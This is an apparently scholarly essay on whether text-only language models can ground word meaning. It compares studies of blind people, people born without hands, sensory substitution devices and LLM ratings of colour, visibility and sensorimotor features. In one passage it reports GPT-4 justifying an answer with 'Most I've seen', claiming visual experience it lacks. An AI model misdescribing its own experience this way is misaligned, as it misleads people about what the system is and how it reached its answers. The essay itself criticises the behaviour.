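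In these studies, blind people often lacked arbitrary facts rather than deeper understanding, nearly the reverse of what one might expect. Bedny told the National Eye Institute (2021) that the common intuition since Locke has been that a blind person could learn arbitrary facts, such as that marigolds are yellow, but would miss any deeper understanding.

Most blind people know that school buses are yellow, and they can only have learned this from being told. But they don't necessarily use what they know about colour to group objects. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) cites an earlier experiment by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when they sorted the items into groups.

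A person could answer the questions about matching colours correctly by knowing only that nature fixes the colour of bananas and manufacturers choose the colour of trousers, without knowing how red differs from green. Evidence about blind people's knowledge of the colours themselves is more mixed. Bedny and colleagues report that, on average, blind people's similarity judgments follow the colour wheel, with red next to orange and orange next to yellow, but that some individuals' judgments differ greatly from it. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from early in life share the odd intuition that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. Language apparently passes on even associations of this kind, in a weaker form.

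### Blind people and language models on the same questions

*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025) compared 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked them how many colours various manufactured objects are likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. In each pair, many colours would help the first object do its job but would be useless or distracting on the second.

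All three gave more colours to the first kind. People's estimates correlated strongly with separate ratings of how useful many colours would be (0.82 for the blind group and 0.84 for the sighted group). When asked about the fairy tale book, one sighted person mentioned the books at home, while a blind person said that colours grab a child's attention. Hauptman and colleagues conclude that blind people work out how colourful a thing is from what its maker wanted.

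Individual blind people's estimates correlated with the average of a sighted comparison group at 0.59, compared with 0.72 for individual sighted people. GPT-4's estimates correlated with both groups at about 0.5. In a finer test based on the difference within each pair, GPT-4 resembled the blind group (0.60) but not clearly the sighted group (0.23, not significant). Hauptman and colleagues take the overall pattern as a sign that blind people and GPT-4 learn from language in partly different ways. They may be right, but the within-pair result looks more like a similarity, which would be expected if both relied on language while sighted people also used their memories.

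GPT-4's explanations are poor evidence of how it reaches its answers. It justified its answer about instruction manuals with "Most I've seen usually have a base color", repeating the way sighted people talk, although it had never seen one. People can also make up reasons after answering, but a blind person who explains an answer by referring to a child's attention is at least not presenting sighted people's experience as their own.

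Models do better than blind people on arbitrary facts about colour. According to Hauptman and colleagues, only half of the blind participants in the earlier studies called bananas yellow and polar bears white, while all the sighted participants did. GPT-4, trained on text, correctly answers that aardvarks are brown and axolotls are pink. Some smaller models answer "green" for bananas, because people mention a banana's colour mostly when it is unusual. So text contains these facts, but a learner needs a great deal of it to recover them and has to allow for what writers leave out.

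The second comparison is about seeing itself. Wang, Musz and colleagues (2024), in *Intuitive Theory of Vision in Congenitally Blind and Sighted Adults*, read short stories aloud to 20 blind and 40 sighted adults. In each story, someone glanced or stared at a person who was right next to them, across the street or at the far end of the block. Participants rated how likely the observer was to notice seven features, ranging from a pea-sized mole to a T-shirt. The researchers then fitted an equation to the ratings:

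log(visibility) = a + b × log(distance) + c × log(size) + d × duration

Here duration is −1 for a glance and +1 for a stare, and a, b, c and d are numbers estimated separately for each group. In every group, the number for distance (b) was negative and the numbers for size and duration were positive, so all of the groups understood that things are harder to see when they are small, far away or only glimpsed.

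The groups differed over how much distance matters. The value of b was −0.12 for blind people, and −0.36 and −0.26 for two groups of sighted people. The end of the block is about 79 metres away and the other side of the street about 15 metres, which is a ratio of 5.2. Moving someone from the nearer position to the farther one therefore multiplies visibility by

5.2^−0.12 ≈ 0.82 for the blind group

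5.2^−0.36 ≈ 0.55 and 5.2^−0.26 ≈ 0.65 for the sighted groups

Blind people thought the extra distance reduces visibility by 18%, while sighted people thought 45% or 35%. Both gave similar estimates of the time it takes to walk a block, so they agreed about how long a block is. Blind people also gave less weight to size and rated seeing as more likely overall. Wang and colleagues suggest that people get the framework from language and then adjust the numbers through their own sight.

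LNU, Pernell and colleagues (2024), in *Language captures rich information about perceptibility*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scenarios of this kind, about hearing as well as seeing. The models' ratings correlated highly with those of blind and sighted people, and GPT-4's answers changed with size, distance and duration much as people's did. Both models underestimated what people can perceive, whereas the blind participants had overestimated what people can see. Language seems to make clear whether each factor helps or hinders perception, but not exactly by how much. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be better calibrated. The comparison is useful mainly because a blind person might base their answers on having heard sounds fade with distance, and GPT-4 could not.

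### Understanding actions without having performed them

A text-only model lacks the ability to act as well as the ability to perceive. Some theories hold that people understand what someone else is doing by covertly imitating it in their own motor system. Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues proposed this after finding mirror neurons, brain cells in monkeys that are active both when the animal performs an action and when it watches one. If the strong version of this theory is right, someone born without hands should struggle to recognise what other people do with theirs.

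Vannuscorps and Caramazza tested this in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016) with five people born without fully formed upper limbs. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), they extended the study to eight such people and compared them with 27 people with typical limbs. Participants watched clips of an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar. Each clip started at a third of a second and got longer in up to 14 steps. The eight people typically recognised the action after 4.3 steps, so they needed no more information than the comparison group, who typically took 4.7.

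In a harder test, the actor appeared only as 12 moving dots at the joints. Seven of the eight participants could use their legs normally or nearly so, and the group recognised a median of 18 out of 20 leg and whole-body actions, about the same as the comparison group's 17. For arm and hand actions, they recognised 10, compared with the comparison group's 14. They recognised nearly all of the same arm and hand actions in ordinary video.

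Two of the first five participants had done well with the dots, so in 2016 Vannuscorps and Caramazza concluded that vision was enough even for such poor displays. After testing more people, they changed their minds. They now think people can recognise familiar actions in good conditions without covert imitation, but that it helps when the display is hard to interpret, perhaps by keeping the movement in mind for longer. Testing with only clear videos would not have revealed this effect, which is a reason for caution about any learner that does well on ordinary questions.

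Action verbs gave a similar result. In *Conceptual processing of action verbs with and without motor representations* (2019), Vannuscorps and Caramazza timed two people with severely reduced upper limbs as they judged whether verbs referred to concrete or abstract actions. Some verbs named actions they had done, such as writing, and others named actions they had never done, such as shovelling. They showed no detectable advantage for the actions they had done. However, the study had only two participants, and people can learn that shovelling is a concrete action by watching someone do it.

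Defenders of the motor theory can cite patients who lose the ability to recognise actions after damage to the brain's motor areas. Vannuscorps and Caramazza answer that such damage usually spreads beyond those areas, and that some patients with badly impaired movement still recognise actions normally. They accept that people born without upper limbs may have developed unusually good vision to compensate, though they know of no evidence for this. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* concedes the same about people born with facial paralysis. Their success shows that a brain can recognise expressions without imitating them, but typical brains may still use imitation.

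More important for text-only models, these people learned about hands by watching them all their lives, not from descriptions. They could also act in other ways, and one writes, types and eats with his feet. These cases show that seeing an action can largely make up for never having performed it, but that doesn't help a model that has neither seen nor performed one.

### From one missing sense to all of them

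Evidence that people can do without sight, or without hands, does not show that a learner can do without every sense and every kind of action at once. Trott warns against treating blind people and language models as comparable at all. In Trott's view, the research on blindness shows only that understanding visual words does not strictly require visual experience.

Blind people learn much of what words mean through their other senses. They learn what "round" and "furry" mean by touch, so when they hear that a bear has fur, they already know what fur feels like. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) found that blind people produced fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and for objects too large or awkward to handle, but not for objects that people can pick up and use. Their knowledge was closest to sighted people's for things they could have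 handled.

Blind people may also draw on what they feel in their own bodies. *Embodied language of emotions* asked blind and sighted people which parts of the body go with which emotions. All the groups gave similar answers, with correlations above 0.79. The researchers also predicted the answers from how words are distributed in Italian text. These predictions correlated at 0.38 with the answers of people blind from birth and at 0.29 with those of sighted people, so blind people followed the word patterns a little more closely. Both correlations are far below 0.79. A better language model might have predicted more, but much of the gap could come from something that blind and sighted people share and text lacks, such as having felt their own hearts race.

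Colour is the clearest case of learning from language alone, since only sight can detect it. Even so, blind people use their own experience to interpret what they hear about it. They infer that a fairy tale book is colourful because they know what it is like to want a child's attention, which they learned partly by living among other people. They can also ask a sighted friend whether two socks match, wear them and find out if the friend was wrong. A model is trained on what people have written, with no chance during training to get a reply from the writers. Even deafblind people usually learn language by touch from someone who is with them and can respond.

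Blind people may also process language differently. In people blind from birth, the visual cortex helps with other non-visual tasks, and *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* suggests that it gives them extra capacity for language too. This makes it harder to treat a blind person as a sighted person with one source of information removed.

The models' results on colour and visibility partly fill the gap, because a text-only model lacks all the senses. GPT-4's answers show that text contains much of what blind people know about these subjects, along with many facts they do not pick up. But GPT-4 learned from vastly more language than any person encounters, as Wang and colleagues point out, and it may have reached similar answers by recalling and combining what people have written. Blind people show that a learner who already understands objects, purposes and other people can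 come to understand colour from language. Their case cannot show whether text can also supply that background, because they never had to get it from text.

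## Is text a substitute channel in the same sense?

Blind people learn about colour from other people's words, but they interpret those words with the help of touch, hearing and everyday life. A text-only model has only the words. For text to do for the model what a camera and a grid of vibrators do for a device user, it would have to work as a channel from the world. It differs from a device in several ways:

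| | Sensory substitution device | Text that a model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| What causes the signal? | Light from whatever is in front of the camera | Somebody's decision to write those words |
| Is the code fixed? | Yes, one rule covers every picture | Only partly, since meanings vary with context and speaker |
| Does the input change when the scene changes? | Yes, within about a second for the vOICe | No, somebody has to write about the change first |
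| Does a human mind stand between scene and signal? | No, engineers choose the code but not what it conveys | Nearly always (automatic weather records are an exception) |
| Can the receiver test a guess? | Yes, by moving the camera or reaching for the object | Only against more text |

A vibrator on the user's back buzzes because light from one part of the scene is reaching the camera. The word "cup" may be on a page because the writer saw a cup, imagined one, wanted to sell one, or used an idiom such as "not my cup of tea". One sentence about a cup is therefore weak evidence that there is a cup anywhere. Across millions of sentences, though, how people use the word depends on what cups are like. Text also covers things that no camera could pick up, such as who owns the cup and what was in it yesterday.

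*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes language as a shared codebook. A word is an index into a table that speaker and listener both hold, and the content is in the table. But people's tables differ. A study it cites found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that everyone else shared theirs. Single words are also mostly arbitrary, like the random tones that participants in Kucinkas and colleagues' study could not extend to new shapes. Sentences are more systematic. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that word order often follows the order of events, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", and that causes and conditions affect how people build sentences.

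A mathematical result by Merrill and colleagues, which Xie and Alanwar summarize, shows why a fixed code helps. If expressions keep the same value wherever they appear, as "2 + 3" does, a learner can emulate their meanings from the assertions in a text alone. If their values can change with context, as that of "it is raining here" does, there are some languages for which no program could do this. The vOICe meets the first condition because a given column of pixels always makes the same chord. English does not meet it, although a learner might still get close enough for most purposes.

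Text is also a much narrower channel. Across 17 languages, speech carries about 39 bits per second. A vOICe picture has 64 by 64 pixels, and choosing one of 16 levels of grey takes 4 bits, so each one-second scan can encode up to

64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 bits

This is about 420 times as much, though a listener extracts only a small part of it. For models, the volume of training text makes up for the narrow channel. By age 20, a person has taken in roughly 30 to 400 million words, and a large language model trains on a thousand to a hundred thousand times as many.

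Text passes through a writer's mind, and this separates it from a sensory substitution device more than the amount of information does. In this respect text is more like testimony than sensation. If someone points the device's camera at a bowl and mistakes it for a cup, the device still delivers the outline of a bowl. If the same person writes "there is a cup on the table", a reader can't tell from the sentence that the object is a bowl. The writer has also already separated the cup from the table and named both, while a device user has to find out where one ends and the other begins.

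Conversation is a little closer to using a device than training is. Someone could walk through a house and type a description of it to a trained model. Training would then correspond to the practice that device users need, and the typed description to the live signal. The model could even output a question about whether the cup is still there, but the other person would do all the looking.

### Could anyone perceive the world through text?

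Yetman's argument that text belongs with light and sound has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Perceptual processing starts with receptivity to a source of perceptual signal, such as light, pressure waves or chemicals in the air.
2. Something is a source of this kind if a suitably receptive agent could, with further processing, perceive the world through it.
3. Human-written text carries enough information about the world to be such a source.
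4. Recent language models are suitably receptive to it.
5. So symbols can be grounded in a system whose only input is text.

Yetman does not call the models perceivers, because receptivity belongs to the earliest stages of perception and a system could have it without the later stages.

Premise 1 fits the device studies, which also show that the list of sources is open. Nobody evolved to find shapes in chords.

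Premises 2 and 3 are harder to combine than they look. A person who receives a telegram about a fire may learn a great deal about the fire but does not perceive it. Showing that text carries enough information therefore does not show that any agent, however well equipped, could perceive through it. People see stars by light that left them years ago, so the delay between events and text does not rule out perception. A better reason for doubt is that what a text conveys depends on what the writer believed. Yetman could reply that the writer, like a lens, is just another intermediary between the event and the reader, and that lenses distort too.

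That reply works for information about kinds of things. Errors by individual writers partly cancel out, and what remains reflects what cups and fires are generally like. The reply works less well for information about particular things. When Siegle and Warren's participants located a lamp with a light sensor on one finger, the buzzing depended on that particular lamp and where it stood at that moment. A training corpus has no such relation to any lamp within the model's reach. Premise 3 is plausible if "the world" means kinds of things, but perception is normally of a particular thing.

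There is some evidence for premise 4. In the study by LNU and colleagues, GPT-4's judgments of what people can see and hear were largely humanlike. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, report that telling a text-only model to "see" or "hear" moves its internal representations towards those of systems that process images or sound. So models do seem to pick up perceptual information from text and to organise it partly by sense. A sceptic can accept this and say that the models have absorbed a great deal of testimony about perception. Asking more questions is unlikely to settle the matter because, as Trott points out in *Language models and the ineffable*, a model can plausibly learn whatever people put into words without knowing what the words describe. This makes it nearly impossible to measure whether the model knows.

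One might instead ask whether text input is itself a sense. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding*, identifies three elements in the idea of a sense: input from outside, a rich kind of experience, and analogue or picture-like representation. A user of the vibrating chair has all three, including picture-like representation, because the pattern on the skin has the same layout as the scene. A text-only model has input from outside, but its tokens are not picture-like, and whether it has any experience is unknown. Chalmers is willing to call text a sense on the loosest definition, which would also count a bank's computer as having a sense.

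Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if receptivity to an informative source is enough for grounding. Yetman thinks it is. Other writers think grounding requires something more, but they disagree about what.

### What is the octopus missing?

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagine an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways. It learns how their signals follow one another but has never encountered the objects they describe, such as coconuts. Bender and Koller conclude more generally that nothing could learn meaning from form alone, where form is the marks or pulses themselves and meaning is the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. The octopus has access only to the expressions, so by this argument more signals would not help it learn meaning.

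*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that a speaker's intentions determine what an expression means on a given occasion, since people can use the same expression to convey different things. If language models lack intentions, nothing determines what their sentences mean. The paper appeals to grounding to argue that they do lack intentions, on the view that a system trained only on text has no information about the things its words stand for.

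That last claim is hard to defend if "information" has its ordinary scientific sense, in which smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. Text about coconuts likewise exists partly because of coconuts. The argument from intentions also applies mainly to sentences, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière are concerned with states inside a system. Some of these states, such as the responses of visual cortex cells to edges, represent things without anyone intending them to. A model's vectors could be about coconuts in this modest way even if the model never means anything by the word "coconut". Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not arguing that models understand language.

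Harnad, in *Language writ large* (2025), agrees that the world has shaped text. He even suggests that sentences, in enormous numbers, come to resemble what they describe, and that this helps explain why ChatGPT does so much better than he expected. But he calls verbal grounding parasitic on direct sensorimotor grounding, which the people who wrote the training text have and the model does not.

Harnad therefore distinguishes two versions of Alan Turing's test. In one, a machine must be indistinguishable from a person in written conversation. In the other, it must also be indistinguishable in what it can do with the things it talks about, so it must be a robot. He prefers the robot test because of an argument by John Searle, who imagined carrying out a Chinese-speaking program by hand. Searle would produce perfect Chinese answers without understanding any of them. Nobody could become the robot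 this way, because carrying out its program on paper would not pick up an apple. But this argument is about understanding, and Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim is only about reference. Harnad needs a further reason to think that a state cannot refer to apples unless its owner can handle them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think there is no such reason. Most people can think about enriched uranium and refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having had contact with either, because a chain of testimony connects them to both. A language model is another link in such a chain.

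The comparison with uranium is less favourable to models than it first seems. Someone who reads that uranium is a heavy metal has lifted heavy things and touched metal. That reader relies on testimony about uranium but has direct contact with many other things, whereas a text-only model's entire link to the world goes through writers. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede in their later post that this complete dependence differs substantially from the biological case. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, thinks the difference is enough to leave the grounding problem unsolved. He agrees that reference is the kind of grounding at issue, but objects that a model has inherited its link to the world from people and is not itself coupled to anything it represents.

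If grounding only requires reference, an inherited link to the world may be enough. A surname in an old letter, for example, refers to whoever bore it, even if no living reader could say who that was. But an inherited link is not enough if grounding also requires the receiver to be able to tell when the thing referred to is present, as a trained user of a sensory substitution device can.

### What does training select for?

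Causal links are common, since every effect carries information about its causes. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore also require a history of selection. Edge-detecting cells represent edges because evolution kept them for signalling edges. Only because they have this function can they be wrong, as when an illusion makes them respond to an edge that isn't there.

The immediate job of a language model in training is to predict the next token, and the standard for success is the text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of the sentences that raise the subject say bats are blind and 30% say they can see. The second group is right. A model that matches these proportions has an average error of

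−(0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3) ≈ 0.61

A model that favours the truth, with a probability of 0.9 for "can see" and 0.1 for "blind", has an average error of

−(0.7 × log 0.1 + 0.3 × log 0.9) ≈ 1.64

Training pushes the model towards what people write about bats, whereas someone using a sensory substitution device who is wrong about where a cup is will reach for it and miss.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that predicting text can have the further function of tracking what the text is about. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model with limited capacity does better to keep track of the situation than to memorise descriptions. A model that represents bats as seeing can more easily predict other passages about bats, such as accounts of how they hunt. It could also represent the fact that many people believe otherwise. Coelho Mollo and Millière offer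 this argument cautiously. They think prediction alone is most likely to produce such representations in narrow, rule-governed domains, and their main example is a model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello.

Their stronger argument is about the later stage, when developers train a model on human preferences. In a simplified version, judges read pairs of answers and choose the more truthful one. Training then makes the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. Answers are now judged against the world, and training preserves the internal states that help produce true answers because those states carry information about the world.

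Grindrod objects that models are already impressive without this procedure, so it would be odd for something so marginal to make the difference between having meaning and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive is irrelevant, because very simple animals have states that represent things, while a complex system could produce striking output without such states.

That seems right, but a more serious difficulty is that the judges compare answers with what they believe or can look up, not with bats themselves. A judge who thinks bats are blind will reward the wrong answer. Training therefore selects for states that track what judges accept, which matches the truth only where the judges know it. The theory allows for misrepresentation, so inaccuracy alone is not a problem for it. The problem is that two descriptions of the job, tracking bats and tracking opinions about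 bats, fit most of the training equally well, and where they differ, the training favours opinions. An automatic check on a sum would avoid this, but nobody can check a claim about bats that way.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is misguided to demand perfectly determinate content, because a theory of representation only has to explain what a system does. Similar demands could be made of edge detectors. Still, a device user's success or failure depends directly on the cup, without a judge in between. Coelho Mollo and Millière also accept that a model's states, if they represent anything, may not divide up the world as people do. A state selected because it pleases judges might represent something that overlaps with truth and has no name in English.

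### Four colours on a circle

Conceptual role theories hold that a state gets its meaning from its relations to the system's other states, rather than from causes or history. The meaning of "bachelor", for example, depends heavily on its relations to "unmarried" and "male". Xie and Alanwar report that Piantadosi and Hill use such a theory to argue that a model trained on text can capture important aspects of meaning, since text is full of these relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist only of the inferences they allow, but not for words about things in the world.

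A small example shows what relations can and cannot settle. Place red, yellow, green and blue at equal distances round a circle, in that order, so that neighbours are 90 degrees apart and opposites 180. A learner has four labels, A, B, C and D, going round in that order, and knows every distance between them, but not which colour each label stands for. There are 24 ways to pair labels with colours. If the distances have to match, A can stand for any of the four colours. C is opposite A, so it must stand for the opposite colour. B can be either of the two that remain, and D gets the last one:

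4 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 8

Eight pairings fit equally well, one for each way of turning the circle by a quarter, a half, three quarters or not at all, with or without flipping it over first. The learner could swap yellow and blue and be unable to detect the mistake from the distances.

Uneven spacing removes this ambiguity. On the colour wheel in many drawing programs, red is at 0 degrees, orange at 30, green at 120 and cyan at 180. The six distances are all different:

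| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| red and orange | 30° |
| green and cyan | 60° |
| orange and green | 90° |
| red and green | 120° |
| orange and cyan | 150° |
| red and cyan | 180° |

The label in both the 30-degree pair and the 90-degree pair must be orange. That determines the other labels, so only one of the 24 pairings fits. If people's colour judgments are uneven enough, a learner that recovers the distances from text could in principle identify every colour.

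But it could do so only if it already knew that the labels stood for colours. On a clock face, the hours 12, 1, 4 and 6 are also at 0, 30, 120 and 180 degrees. All six distances are the same as before, so the labels fit the hours exactly as well as they fit the colours.

Text contains much more than distances between colours. It connects red with blood and four o'clock with afternoon tea, which is enough for a human reader to tell colours from times, because the reader knows what blood is. For a learner that starts with nothing, "blood" is another label. Adding labels and relations makes it harder to shuffle the labels without disturbing something, and a large enough structure may have only one arrangement that fits. This rules out mistakes within the structure but doesn't connect it to anything outside, since a pattern can be unique without being about colours.

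Chalmers gives an example where all the relations stay the same but the reference changes. It adapts Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like this one except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Chalmers imagines two physically identical thinkers, one on each planet, whose only contact with their surroundings is language. Both use the word "water" in exactly the same way, but one refers to H₂O and the other to XYZ, because the words they have received trace back to different liquids.

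Coelho Mollo and Millière go further by imagining an untrained model whose randomly chosen settings happen to match those of a fully trained one. It would produce the same sentences, but on their account its states would not refer to anything, because no process selected them for any job. Many people will find this hard to believe of a system that answers every question correctly, but anyone who rejects it needs another explanation of why the labels stand for colours and not for hours.

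Chalmers gives structure a large role, but he doesn't rely on it for everything. He argues that a being with no senses and no language could think about mathematics, about itself, and about the possibility that something causes its thoughts. It could not think about Barack Obama, because nothing would connect it to him. If it had language, it could pick up the name from sentences that trace back to the man. It could also use "red" knowledgeably, but only by relying on people who can see. Chalmers calls such beings largely structuralist thinkers. He doesn't claim that language models are among them, only that a lack of senses would not prevent the models from thinking. Xie and Alanwar describe the limit in terms of their codebook, where text holds the indices and the relations among them while the senses supply the content, so a model has to infer each entry from its neighbours.

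### How does anyone find out what the labels stand for?

A device user can settle the question by contact with objects. For example, a wristband might have four vibrators spaced evenly round the wrist, each buzzing when a small camera detects a different colour. The wearer knows the order of the four colours on the circle, but not which vibrator stands for which colour or which way round the colours run, which leaves the same eight possibilities as before.

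The wearer holds up a ripe tomato, and one vibrator buzzes. If that vibrator stands for red, there are still two ways to match the vibrators to colors, because yellow and blue could be swapped. A lime doesn't help, since green is opposite red in both, but a lemon shows which vibrator stands for yellow. The buzzing also starts when the tomato comes into view and stops when a hand covers the camera, so the wearer has good reason to think the signal is about the tomato and not about the time of day.

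A wearer who has been blind from birth learns which buzzing goes with tomatoes by handling them, but knows that tomatoes are red only because other people have said so. So even with sensory substitution, the wearer relies partly on testimony, though it is testimony about an object the wearer can hold.

A text-only model may not need to be shown a red object for its word "red" to refer to the colour. The people who wrote "red" were often looking at red things, and on Chalmers's view, or Coelho Mollo and Millière's, that history can determine what the word refers to without the model having to find out. This would explain how the model's labels could be about colours, but it gives the model no way to check that it has matched them to the right colours.

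Søgaard makes a different proposal. As Xie and Alanwar summarize it, reference is probably learnable from raw text because word co-occurrence statistics are stable across languages and kinds of input. If the map of colours in text has the same uneven shape as a map derived from images, the two can be aligned by shape to find which points correspond. This requires both maps, which a researcher with a camera has but a text-only model does not.

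People can also supply the missing anchors in writing. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave models a few examples pairing colour words with the three numbers that specify a colour on a screen. Like the tomato and the lemon, the examples fix a few points and leave the structure to place the rest. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as a task whose standard of success depends on how the world is, since a wrong answer would produce the wrong colour on a screen. But the model receives the numbers only as text, so someone else has to look at the screen to detect the error.

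## What do text-only models recover about the perceptible world?

The relations among a model's representations may not determine what those representations refer to, but researchers can measure how closely the relations match the ones people perceive. A poor match would count against step 3 of the argument, that human-written text carries enough of the world's structure. A good match would support it, unless the model is only repeating what people have said about their perceptions.

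### Comparing two tables of similarities

The usual method is representational similarity analysis. Researchers choose a set of items, measure how far apart each pair is for people and for the model, and compare the two sets of distances.

Suppose that people and two models rate three things for smell and taste, from 0 to 5 (the numbers are invented):

| | People (smell, taste) | Model A | Model B |
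|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 3, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
| Noodles | 3, 4 | 2, 2 | 4, 2 |
| Roses | 5, 0 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |

The distance between two items is √(difference in smell² + difference in taste²). For people, pasta and roses are √(2² + 5²) ≈ 5.4 apart. The full set of distances is:

| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta and noodles | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Noodles and roses | 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
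| Pasta and roses | 5.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

A rank correlation then measures how closely the order of the model's distances matches the order of people's. With three pairs, it is 1 − ΣD²/4, where D is the difference between a pair's rank for people and its rank for the model. Model A has the same order as people, so it scores 1, even though all its ratings differ from theirs. Model B puts noodles closest to roses, which moves two pairs by one rank each and gives 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. A random order would match perfectly one time in six, so real studies use far more items. With 4,442 words, there are almost 10 million pairs.

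A second measure compares only nearest neighbours. For people, the nearest item to pasta is noodles, the nearest to noodles is pasta and the nearest to roses is noodles. Model A matches people on all three, while Model B matches on two and scores 2/3. Researchers often use this measure to compare a language model with a vision model, usually with each item's ten nearest neighbours.

Early results were encouraging. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues found that language models arrange colour words much as people perceive the colours. In 2022 Patel and Pavlick, whose colour experiment was discussed earlier, found that text-only models could also extend spatial terms such as "left" and "right" to new cases. In 2023 Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT models to judge similarities in six sensory domains, including pitch, colour and taste, and found that the models' judgements correlated with people's in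 all six.

### Ratings of 4,442 words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They compared models' ratings of about 4,442 words with two published sets of human ratings. The Glasgow norms, from 829 people, include seven features that do not name any sense or body part, such as how good or bad a thing is, how exciting it is and how easy to imagine. The Lancaster norms, from 3,500 people, cover the five familiar senses, interoception (the sense of what is happening inside one's own body) and actions with five parts of the body. For "flower", a rater would say how much they experience it through each of these, such as by smelling, by touching or by using their hands.

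GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro had also trained on images. The researchers collected the OpenAI models' answers in mid-2023, two years before the paper came out, and all four models are now long out of date. At first the models replied that they had no body and could not experience anything, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each word.

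Xu and colleagues checked, for each model and feature, whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no significant shortfall in this many cases:

| Kind of feature | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

The other three models fell short on every sense and every kind of action.

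The similarity tables only partly match the paper's summary, in which agreement falls from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor features. For the OpenAI models, the correlation with people's tables was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower for sensory features than for non-sensorimotor ones, but 0.20 to 0.22 lower for motor features. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both sensory and motor features, which did not differ significantly from each other.

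Xu and colleagues suggest that motor features are hard for models either because people seldom describe their movements or because this knowledge depends on moving. Another possible reason is that people agree less about actions. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Trott and Bergen (2026) had people rate ambiguous words in sentences, such as "table" meaning furniture or a grid of data. One person's ratings correlated with the average of everyone else's at 0.64 for the senses but only about 0.47 for actions. Noisier human ratings lower any model's score, but they do not explain the whole gap, because the comparison with individual people already allows for disagreement.

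Later tests have mostly found a milder form of the same weakness. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, gave questions from the same two sets of norms to eight models, including GPT-4o, and again found less agreement on the senses than on the other features. Some errors came from the weaker models. People rate "lemon" 4.45 out of 5 for taste, GPT-4o rated it 4.49, and the much smaller Gemma-2-9B rated it 0.01. *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models* reports that, among four models tested on 385 words from the Lancaster norms, the more advanced ones followed people's ratings more closely.

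*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) covers 21 models, including the most recent. The models rated nouns on dimensions such as colour, touch and taste, and the best model's correlation with human raters came within about 0.1 of the correlation between human raters.

The same models did much worse on an open-ended task, in which Chlapanis and colleagues asked people and models to list any properties or situations they associated with an abstract word. For "art", a person might list a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social matters, and verbal associations. They then measured whether the same words drew the same kinds of answer from models and people. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38, while the estimated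 correlation between two groups of people was about 0.97. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the other models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. Larger models were not reliably closer to people. The words were translated from a German study, which may have lowered the scores, but the top score in a second experiment with a different list was 0.37. Rewording the prompt did not close the gap either. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover these dimensions when asked about them, but do not use them as people do when answering freely.

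### Do models that have seen pictures do better?

If text leaves out what things look like, training on images should improve a model's answers about sight. Xu and colleagues found signs of this; GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on features that people associate with vision, such as how easy something is to imagine. Across the 18 features, how strongly people associate a feature with vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

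However, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than its training images. Training on images does not easily explain GPT-4's improvement on taste. Individual people agreed with one another about taste much more than with GPT-3.5 (a difference of 2.79 standard deviations), but hardly more than with GPT-4 (0.05). In a supplementary test, the text-only model DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4. Conde and colleagues found that multimodal models were no better than text-only ones on the visual ratings.

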